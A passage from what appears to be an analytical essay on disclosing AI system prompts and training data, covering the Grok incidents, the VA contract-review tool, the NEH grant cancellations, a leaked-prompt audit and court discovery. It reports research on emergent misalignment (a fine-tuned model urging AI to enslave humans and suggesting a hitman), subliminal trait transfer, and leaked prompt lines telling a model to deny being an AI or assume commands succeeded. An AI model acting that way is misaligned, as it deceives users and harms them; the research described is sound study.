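Copying threatens some companies more than others. Anthropic and xAI publish prompts and are still among the leading AI companies, presumably because publishing a prompt does not let competitors copy the model. A small firm that builds on another company's model may have little of its own except the prompt, so publication could harm it much more.

A second argument is that safeguards are easier to get around when people can read them. If a prompt tells the assistant to discuss dangerous doses only with nurses, a reader learns to claim to be a nurse. Users would discover such a weak rule by trial and error anyway, which is the usual reply to this argument, but publication would save them the effort. A company may therefore reasonably keep such a rule hidden until it has something sturdier in place.

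Companies also worry about secrets inside the prompt, such as passwords or the addresses of internal databases. Security specialists hold that a prompt should never contain anything whose exposure would do harm. Suppose a company's assistant can search staff records, and its prompt says to show salaries only to managers. Anyone who talks the assistant out of that rule can see everyone's pay. If the database itself checks each user's permissions, the assistant cannot show salaries to unauthorized users, whatever its prompt says, and exposing the rule does little damage.

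This is the better way to build a system even if nobody publishes the prompt, since the company cannot count on the prompt staying hidden. It also removes most of the security case for secrecy. A company with a badly designed prompt has a good reason to delay publication until it fixes the prompt, but not to keep the prompt secret permanently.

### What the main companies publish

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, compared AI companies' practices in November 2025. It found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did not. Neumann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most developers keep their prompts confidential.

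Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes to them. By November 2025 the log included three versions each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. These prompts do not apply when other businesses build on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. The software developer Simon Willison found that the published text left out the descriptions of the model's tools. This omission matters because the descriptions can affect when the model searches the web and what it does with the results.

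xAI publishes more. It released its prompts after unauthorised changes to them had caused public failures of its chatbot, Grok. Its public repository on GitHub contains prompts for the Grok website and for several features on the social network X, under a licence that lets other people reuse them. It also includes text that xAI adds when outside developers use its models, a layer that even those developers might otherwise not see. Anyone can compare successive versions line by line, but readers have to trust that the published text is the one actually running.

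OpenAI's public Model Spec is only a partial substitute, because it sets out general rules and not the instructions for any one product.

Companies that keep prompts secret can still be honest about having them. Some providers let a model keep its prompt confidential but do not let it deny that the prompt exists. American courts similarly require a party that withholds a privileged document to list it, in general, so that the other side can challenge the decision to withhold it. A user who learns that a medical chatbot has confidential instructions can ask the company about them or treat the chatbot's recommendations with more caution.

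### What users want to know

The survey of 109 people by Neumann and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on what users want. The researchers sorted the instructions in the collected prompts into seven topics, including the model's role, its communication style, its safety rules and the quality of its answers. They then showed participants real examples and asked about benefits, risks, disclosure and control. Only 12 per cent of participants had been completely unaware that such instructions existed.

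About 68 per cent definitely wanted some transparency, another 21 per cent wanted it in certain situations, and 11 per cent wanted none. Participants often mentioned sensitive tasks, such as legal, medical or financial advice, and times when a model had refused a harmless request. Their most common reasons for wanting transparency were to trust the system and to learn its capabilities and limits.

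The full prompt was the most popular format for disclosure, at 27 per cent, followed by a summary at 23 per cent. When participants could choose particular topics, they most often picked safety and legal compliance, along with the quality of answers. They were least interested in technical details of how the system operates. The most popular times for disclosure were at first use, after an update and on demand in the settings.

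Most participants also accepted some arguments for keeping prompts secret, with 73 per cent accepting security risks as a valid reason and 57 per cent accepting the potential for misuse. They had much less sympathy for companies' worries about their brands or legal liability. While 79 per cent wanted some influence over the prompt, only 8 per cent wanted to edit it without restrictions.

The survey is limited because all the participants spoke English and most used AI at least several times a week. Saying yes to transparency is also easy in a questionnaire that has just explained hidden instructions, and few people may open a settings page to read a prompt of thousands of words. Companies might respond to the support for summaries by publishing only those, but a company that writes its own summary decides what to leave out. A summary of the benefits office's prompt could truthfully say that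 the assistant "assesses household income" without mentioning that it counts loans as income.

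## What have disclosed prompts shown about deployed systems?

Since 2025, outsiders have been able to read the instructions behind three AI systems whose results had caused public disputes. xAI published the prompts for its chatbot Grok, a source gave reporters the prompts for a contract-review tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and a lawsuit revealed the questions an official had asked ChatGPT about humanities grants. In each case the text helped explain results whose causes outsiders could otherwise only have guessed at, though bad wording was seldom the only problem.

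### Grok in May and July 2025

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X kept bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such reply, to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. Two days later, xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or publish the wording. Grok gave a version of the instruction when users asked, but models can invent such text.

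Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. Two such changes in about three months suggest that too many people could edit the prompt without review. Publishing the prompts helps prevent this only if every edit has to go through the public file.

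Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated the public instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Because the new policy had made the instructions public, anyone could read the added line and suspect it was a cause, which had not been possible in May.

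xAI's own explanation was different. On the night of 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that ran before the model added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones the company had stopped using. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether the behaviour goes away, and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the last to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones.

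The published line about politically incorrect claims is not among those three. xAI's experiments may have ruled it out as the cause, but outsiders could not repeat them without the code that assembled the full prompt. If xAI's account is right, the public file did not match what Grok was receiving during those 16 hours, and it led readers to suspect the wrong sentence. Publication quickly gave outsiders a plausible cause, but xAI found the cause it settled on by itself. A record of the complete text sent to the model at a given moment would have been much more useful than a file of what xAI meant to send.

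Even a complete prompt might not have been enough to explain Grok's behavior. xAI said the faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). Both statements can be true, because the same instruction can affect differently trained models in different ways. A reader who has only the prompt can't tell how much the prompt and the model each contributed.

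### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, did part of this work at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. He used AI to help write a review tool and finished the first version on his second day. The tool prompted an OpenAI model to label each contract as "munchable" or not. Lavingia used that word for contracts the department could cancel.

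ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts from a source and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing. The department had not disclosed that AI played a prominent role in choosing contracts to cut, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Lavingia had already posted a version of the script on GitHub in late March, with Musk's approval, but ProPublica's article in June was the first detailed examination of it. Readers could find the rules in the GitHub version, but they needed the list of flagged contracts to see the results.

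The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the system prompt from ProPublica. The prompt first described the model as an assistant for analysing government contracts. It classified systems "directly supporting patient care" as not "munchable", meaning that their contracts should not be cancelled. Later instructions covered consultants, diversity programmes, "soft services" and work that the department's own staff could do. ProPublica's line-by-line analysis found that Lavingia, who wrote the prompt, had left important terms undefined, including what made a consultant "necessary". The model also had no information about how the department worked or which contracts federal law required.

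The software went through each contract twice, first to extract details such as its value and then to decide whether it was "munchable." Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department was already paying for.

Some of the errors were large. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and a public database held the correct figures. It flagged internet service for the department's offices as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also failed to find the relevant details of a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, so it classified the contract as administrative support and flagged it.

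The prompt did not define patient care, which explains the errors on the internet contracts. The code's 10,000-character limit probably explains many of the other errors. It probably also explains why the model flagged very few diversity programmes, since the first pages of a contract rarely mention them. No one would expect that result from the prompt alone, in which Lavingia told the model to flag such programmes.

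The prompt's wording also showed how the tool had been corrected. Lavingia had added clarifications after earlier mistakes, and ProPublica found that all of them dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that a previous version was not aggressive enough. A list of the tool's results could not have shown that the people correcting it were pushing it to flag more contracts.

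The harm the tool did is much less clear. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the department had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Lavingia said that nobody cancelled a contract without human review and that staff later corrected the wrong values. The department also described several stages of review, but employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. The prompt shows how the department produced its list, but determining how much the list influenced the cancellations would require records of those reviews.

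After Lavingia posted the code, contractors contacted him, some to learn why they had lost a contract and others to avoid losing one. The disclosure thus helped people challenge results and perhaps game the test. A company that knew about the limit could mention patient care on its first page, which would have been accurate for the firm that maintained the ceiling lifts.

### The humanities grants

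In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. In one version of the letter to grantees, the agency wrote that the grant no longer served its needs and priorities, and that it was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. The agency gave no reason specific to the project. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grantees sued.

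The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. None of them showed who had selected the grants, what criteria they used or that they used AI (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026). Judge Colleen McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and allowed discovery, which produced about 3,700 more documents. The associations made the main evidence public with a motion on 6 March 2026, according to ACLS (2026), one of the plaintiffs. The evidence included a 248-page exhibit of more than 1,100 prompts and replies (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, *Federal Government Used ChatGPT for Decision to Cut Grant*, 2026).

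The agency's staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE then searched grants that staff had marked "N/A" for more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes." or "No." and explain its answer in under 120 characters. This was a user message, not a system prompt, but it served the same purpose because Fox repeated it for every grant.

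Fortune (2026) quotes a sentence from the exhibit, absent from the court's version of the prompt, that told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Yet two of the replies quoted in the ruling begin with those phrases. Either Fox used more than one version of the prompt or ChatGPT did not follow part of it. Even with an exhibit this detailed, it can be hard to tell which instructions produced which answer.

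Fox had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. His question included the words "at all", so almost any connection could count. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws and a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. It also answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme on war literature for veterans in West Texas. Comparing the two replies reveals a difference in treatment that the organisers of the Chinese American project could not have discovered from a standard cancellation letter.

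A bad explanation can expose a bad decision even to someone who does not know that a chatbot wrote it. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that the explanations came from ChatGPT, but he could see that some of them made no sense. He asked Fox to spare any grant whose explanation showed no connection to DEI. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent the letters under McDonald's name.

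On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. By her count, DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants because of a supposed link to DEI. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to the Free Speech Center (2026).

The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had described the replies as an intermediate step, but the government could not name a case in which he had rejected one and kept the grant. Her reasoning should apply to other public bodies that adopt a model's classifications without checking them.

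McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have guessed that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the replies do not establish it, and ChatGPT did answer no for some grants. To test this, someone would have to give ChatGPT the same descriptions with a neutral question and compare the answers.

The plaintiffs did not need the prompt for every part of their case. In 2025, before discovery, McMahon had already found them likely to win on free speech, because the government had targeted grants for the projects' viewpoints and their association with the previous administration. She was not persuaded that DOGE had acted without authority until she saw evidence of who had really chosen the grants. The plaintiffs added the equal-protection claim only after discovery. ChatGPT's replies were among the main evidence for that claim, since hundreds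 of them gave a grant's focus on a particular race, sex or religion as the reason for answering yes.

### An audit of 88 leaked prompts

Three systems that became scandals are a poor guide to ordinary systems. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the prompts of 88 commercial products, including 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants. The prompts came from six public GitHub collections of leaked or disclosed prompts.

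The audit sorts instructions under eight headings:

1. openness about being an AI;
2. truthfulness;
3. privacy;
4. safe use of tools;
5. respect for users' choices;
6. handling of unsafe requests;
7. prevention of harm;
8. fairness.

Under each heading, an instruction can be protective of users or problematic for them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. They called an instruction problematic only if all three experts agreed.

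The paper reports 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones, on 1,818 separate passages. Its abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, and the paper does not explain the difference. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight headings. Thirty-four products, or 39 per cent, had at least one problematic instruction. One prompt instructed the model never to say that it was an AI language model, and another instructed the model to assume that a command had worked if the expected output did not appear.

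The most common problems concerned users' choices, often because a coding assistant or agent had instructions to carry out its plan without asking for confirmation, which some users presumably want. The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including "Never end or suggest ending the conversation". Many readers would call that instruction problematic, so the 39 per cent figure depends a good deal on how strictly the experts judged the passages.

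Lin and colleagues also report that prompts became more protective, with the average number of protective instructions per product rising from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025. But the average prompt also grew, from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so the number of protective instructions per thousand characters fell somewhat. Counting instructions favours companies that write long prompts, such as Anthropic, which came first with 62.3 per product. A smaller concern is that Anthropic's own model proposed the labels, although people checked them.

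The sample is probably also biased toward products whose prompts are easy to extract or that interest technical users. Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the leaked prompts were in use. The team found 50 of the 88 products in other collections, but the prompts overlapped by more than 70 per cent for only 22 of them. Different dates and missing tool descriptions explain some of the mismatches. Even a close match does not prove that a prompt was in use, because one collector could have copied from another.

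A more basic limit is that the audit excludes "core logic", the instructions a product needs to do its job. This is reasonable for a study of safeguards in consumer products, but the definition of a "munchable" contract and Fox's question about DEI were both core logic. The line in the invented benefits office's prompt that counts every deposit as income would probably be excluded too. Such an audit could therefore find no problem with any of the three. It also checks whether a prompt protects the user, but the users in these cases were officials, and the people harmed were contractors, grantees and applicants.

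### Prompt, configuration or the decision to use a model?

In both government cases, the person who wrote the prompt left the hardest question to the model. Lavingia did not explain which services a hospital can do without, and Fox did not explain what DEI meant. Disclosure is best at revealing missing definitions like these, because readers need no technical training to notice them and often know the subject better than the person who wrote the prompt, as a nurse would have known more than Lavingia about ceiling lifts.

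Faults in the configuration are harder to see. Grok's old instructions came in through code. The limit on contract length was a setting, so better wording would not have let the model read page 20 of a contract. To find such faults, an outsider needs both the text that actually reached the model and the model's answers. The humanities exhibit came closest, since it paired each description with the reply, but it did not include ChatGPT's own system prompt.

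The decision to use a model at all is the most serious issue in the Veterans Affairs case. Lavingia said nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, and that it was not really possible even with code. Most of the experts who spoke to ProPublica thought a general-purpose model with so little information about the department should never have been used for the job. A newer model with the full contracts would have made fewer mistakes, but it still would have lacked information about which services the department's staff had time to take over.

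Better AI would have helped the humanities grantees even less. A careful definition of DEI might have saved the grants for the Dutch house and the Roman laws, but it would also have identified the disfavoured projects more accurately, and the court found that cancelling those projects was unconstitutional.

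## How well do prompts and training data predict what a model does?

A conventional program does what its source code specifies, so someone who has the code, the input and the settings can in principle work out the result by hand. This is how an expert could be sure that New Jersey's breath-testing machine was losing a reading. Some DNA programs use random numbers, so their results vary slightly between runs, but the code still specifies what they do with those numbers. A system prompt determines much less of a model's answer, which also depends on the model's weights, the rest of the input and chance, so nobody can work out the answer from the prompt alone.

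As in the forensic cases, validation studies may not cover the version in use. Upturn raised this objection in Pickett's case, and the problem is worse for prompts because they are so easy to change. Experts tested New York's DNA software by running the same cases with and without a change, and this method works just as well for prompts.

Other arguments about TrueAllele don't carry over to prompts. The time needed to read its code was a reason to prefer testing, but most people could read a long system prompt in an hour. But the main argument for disclosing code is that it shows what the program did, and this is much weaker for a prompt. Validation studies are also harder to reuse. Two laboratories with the same version of TrueAllele run the same program, whereas a model that sorts applications well under one office's prompt may do it badly under another's. A provider's general test results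 therefore can't replace tests of the system as the deployer set it up.

### Do models follow their instructions?

Research on this question is contradictory. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 and sorted the papers' claims about system-level instructions into eight goals. Six concern the system: alignment with someone's values, accessibility to people who don't program, adaptability to different tasks, performance, stability and security. The other two concern how to write and maintain the prompts and how to audit them.

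Papers make conflicting claims about how well prompts achieve each of their goals. Some report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers, while others report that models break explicit rules. Models seem to follow values that their developers trained into them, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user writes in a prompt. They can lose track of instructions in long conversations, and reordering the instructions can change their answers. When two instructions conflict, models sometimes follow the one with lower priority. Some studies found that a system prompt made answers more accurate, and others found no measurable effect.

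The review collects claims without pooling results, so it can't show how often a typical model departs from its instructions. Some of the contradictions may only reflect different models and tasks, and companies have since replaced many of the models tested. Still, the review undermines the assumption that reading a system's instructions is enough to know how it behaves. Neumann and colleagues warn that rules built on this assumption, including some American and European ones, risk a "false sense of control". A company could satisfy such a rule by disclosing a prompt that appears to comply with a principle, even if the model behaves differently.

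A prompt is still good evidence of what its author wanted, which is the main reason Lavingia's definition of a "munchable" contract and Fox's question about DEI were damaging. A prompt is also more useful for finding a fault than for ruling one out. In the invented benefits office, the line that counts every deposit as income is wrong even if the model doesn't always obey it, and the office should remove it. If the line had correctly excluded loans, it still would not prove that the assistant had left this loan out of the applicant's income.

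### The same information in a different place

Even the exact wording of an instruction is not enough to predict a model's behavior if the reader doesn't know where the instruction was placed. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models which of 50 demographic groups the user belonged to, either in the system prompt ("You are talking to ...") or in the user's message ("I am ..."). Each model then wrote 200 words about each group, and a separate program scored how negative the language was on a scale from 0 to 1.

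For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across all audiences. They averaged these gaps separately for system prompts and user messages, then subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average. A positive number means the model varied its tone more between audiences when the information was in the system prompt.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
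|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

The paper describes the effect as consistent across all six models, but GPT-4o mini showed almost no effect. The effect was large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation when its system prompt identified the user as a nationalist. It described centrists neutrally when the user's message gave the same information, in almost the same terms it used for a socialist user.

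A second experiment asked the models to rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as disaster relief and organ transplants. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the information that the user was Black was in the system prompt, and A, B, C, D when it was in the user's message. Four patients make six pairs, and only B and C swapped places, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. The patients' details were the same both times, and the researchers had set the models to minimise randomness.

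Besides their position, the system prompts differed from the user messages in telling the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction invites the model to take sides, so it may account for much of the effect. The models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. The experiment is still a good reason to ask for the complete input with each part labelled, because a small difference in how someone assembled the input might have changed a ranking.

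### Narrow training data with broad effects

Fine-tuning data can be a misleading guide to what a model does, even though fine-tuning, unlike a prompt, changes the model itself. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe experiments, first reported in 2025, in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, whereas the original model gave none. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful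 or hostile answers was about 50 per cent.

A programmer who read those 6,000 examples would notice the security holes and expect a model that writes bad code, but very little in them would suggest advice about hitmen. Betley and colleagues did not find a similar effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a stated purpose, such as teaching, even though the code was the same.

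A follow-up by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), *Conditional misalignment*, weakened that last finding. It found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version did misbehave when the test questions contained cues from the training requests. The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which is closer to what a company's data might look like. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 22.3 per cent when a system prompt told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a piece of Python text.

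The fault appears only when the prompt and the trained model run together, so anyone who inspects the parts of a system separately can easily miss it. A reviewer who had only the prompt would see a harmless formatting instruction. A reviewer who had only the data would see a minority of bad examples among many good ones, and a tester who asked ordinary questions would find almost nothing wrong.

### How well can a reader predict the effect?

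In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI systems can predict misbehaviour from training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested each for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. The AI forecasters were given 100 training examples and a description of the model, and predicted whether a given failure had become more common.

The score is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models that only read the examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A forecaster built for the task scored 0.80. It combined an AI auditor's reading of the data with how often the failure had followed other training runs and how often the model had shown it before fine-tuning.

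So the data contains useful information, but to use it well, a reader needs a record of what similar data did to other models. Chen and colleagues did not test human readers, and they measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in open conversation. The outcome also depends on the model being trained. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, but someone who has only the data cannot see that activity.

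### Traits that pass through innocuous data

In subliminal learning, unlike in emergent misalignment, a reader may find nothing wrong with the training data. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise the original 2025 experiment. Researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher that gave harmful answers passed on that tendency in the same way.

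Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences, which the teacher had to paraphrase faithfully. A second model checked each paraphrase, and the researchers discarded any that changed the meaning. When a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. The increase was almost as large, 18 points, when the original sentences were insults about dolphins. The effect varied by animal. The preference for eagles rose by 11 points, but those for wolves and elephants rose by less than three, and the result for owls could have been chance.

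The training method can matter more than the data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same 25,800 number sequences, generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. When they adjusted all of the student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time. The figure was 87 per cent when they used the smallest version of a common method that uses fewer computing resources, leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. Both figures come from the setting that produced the strongest effect for that method, so 87 per cent is near the upper limit. Even so, readers given only the full dataset could not tell which of the two models a company had deployed.

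Methods that use a model's weights to trace a trait back to particular training examples do not yet work reliably. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods. The best worked well for one model's preference for dogs but much less well for the same model's preference for elephants, and the researchers could not explain why.

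Reading fine-tuning data can still be useful. The experiments on subliminal learning were done in the laboratory, mostly about favourite animals, and the effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same model. Suppose the benefits office had fine-tuned its assistant on old decisions by its own caseworkers. Subliminal learning would be unlikely because no model wrote those decisions, and a reader could easily check whether the caseworkers had counted loans as income. If a model had written the examples, the reader would also need to know which model it was and how it behaved, which Gisler and colleagues suggest checking.

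### Three gaps in data disclosure

Outsiders rarely get the training data itself. Companies that disclose anything usually publish a description of it, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in policies that rely on such descriptions.

Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for cases where the required disclosure can't achieve its stated purpose. For example, people can't tell from a general summary of sources whether a company trained on their personal information. They would need to search the data itself. Checking whether the data represents the population takes a large random sample or the whole dataset, and even that would not settle whether the model is fair. Shen and colleagues note that representative data is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model, because a developer can give some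 examples more weight during training.

The enforcement gap is that no one checks whether a disclosure is true. Supporters often compare disclosure policies to nutrition labels, which Shen and colleagues argue have a poor record. The US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content, and later stopped such sampling. A false statement about training data would be harder to catch, because an outsider who can only question the model usually can't tell what a disclosure leaves out.

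Finally, the impact gap is that publishing information may not change what companies do or what the public understands. For example, the benefits office could accurately announce that its assistant had learned from several thousand past applications, but this might not help an applicant with a loan.

### How many cases would reveal a harmful prompt change?

Reading a model's prompt and training data is not enough to predict what it will do, so someone has to test it. Suppose a benefits office that receives 10,000 applications a year rewrites its model's prompt, and the share of applications it refuses rises from 10 to 14 per cent. The office would then refuse 400 more applications a year.

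The best test is to run the same applications under both prompts. Some applications are much weaker than others, and comparing each one with itself removes that difference. Chen and colleagues paired their test questions for the same reason. With 50 applications, a tester would on average see five refusals under the old prompt and seven under the new one, which could easily be chance. A standard approximation gives the number needed:

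pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × share of applications whose outcome changes ÷ (difference between the refusal rates)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. The difference here is 0.04, and its square is 0.0016. The share of cases whose outcome changes depends on whether the new prompt also causes some approvals.

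| Newly refused | Newly approved | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | About 200 |
| 7% | 3% | About 490 |
| 12.6% | 8.6% | About 1,040 |

The last row shows the case where an application's outcomes under the two prompts are unrelated, so pairing gives no advantage. A few hundred pairs is a reasonable plan if most applications get the same result under both prompts. This assumes that the applications are a random sample of real ones, that they don't influence one another, that each runs once under each prompt, and that nothing else about the system changes. The tester should also run some applications twice under the old prompt to find out how many outcomes change by chance.

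A single applicant's refusal is very weak evidence of which prompt was used. A refusal has a probability of 0.14 under the new prompt and 0.10 under the old one, a likelihood ratio of 1.4, whereas the ratio for the DNA evidence in *Anderson* was 11.5 trillion. The rise in refusals also doesn't show why a particular applicant was refused. Of every 14 applicants refused under the new prompt, 10 in the table's first row and seven in the second would have been refused under the old prompt too, but the figures don't identify which ones.

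Someone could answer that question by rerunning the applicant's own file. If the assistant refused it in 18 of 20 runs under the new prompt and 2 of 20 under the old, the change of prompt almost certainly caused the difference. Running the file with and without the sister's loan would test the line about deposits in the same way. These tests take a few minutes but require a working system.

### What must come with the prompt

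A disclosed prompt is useful evidence about a decision only when other material accompanies it. The first is proof that the prompt was in use at the time, which requires the date of the decision and the versions of both the prompt and the model. Neumann and colleagues note that frequent edits make it hard to reconstruct which prompt was active at a given time, and they recommend that organisations record every version and the reason for each change.

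The prompt also has to come with the other layers of instruction, each labelled with its position, and any documents the software retrieved. The office can't supply all of this alone, because the provider may have added instructions the office never saw. The disclosure needs the model's settings too, including the randomness of its word choice, the time it had to reason and the threshold for refusal. If someone fine-tuned the model, the disclosure needs the training method as well as the data.

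The ability to rerun the system is the hardest of these to guarantee, since it depends on the provider keeping the old model available. Providers withdraw models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT, and a rerun on a different model would not show what the old one did. An office that uses such a model for decisions should secure access to that version until the time for appeals has passed. The applicant wouldn't need the weights, because an examiner could run the tests on the provider's computers. If the old model is gone, the best remaining evidence is the log of the original case, which records the assistant's answer but can't show how a different prompt would have changed it.

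## What have courts ordered disclosed about newer AI systems?

Judges have been fairly willing to order disclosure of the prompts that users type into AI models. Vendors' instructions to the models have come up less directly, in lawsuits over insurance, hiring, copyright and harm to chatbot users. An order to disclose one does not necessarily reveal the other. In the humanities-grant case, for example, the disclosed question about DEI was a user's prompt, and it revealed nothing about the instructions OpenAI had given ChatGPT.

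### Can users keep their prompts private?

In American courts, attorney-client privilege and the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, can keep a user's prompts out of discovery. According to Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts Privilege and Discovery* (2026), courts ask the same questions about AI as about anything else, such as whether the user kept the material confidential and whether it reflects a party's or lawyer's thinking about the case.

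Whether a user's AI prompts are protected from disclosure depends on who wrote them and why. ACEDS's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), an article for specialists in electronic evidence, contrasts two rulings. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant who had a lawyer used a public AI service without that lawyer's direction, and neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product rule protected the prompts. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the user had no lawyer and was preparing the case alone. The work-product rule applied because entering material into an AI tool does not reveal it to the opponent.

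Expert witnesses have much less privacy because the other side is entitled to test their opinions. The leading case on their prompts is *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, in federal court in Connecticut.

### The Equilon orders

In 2021, the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group in New England, sued the operators of a Shell fuel terminal in New Haven. CLF says the operators failed to prepare the site for floods and severe storms. It hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to report on what Shell's internal records showed about the company's understanding of these risks.

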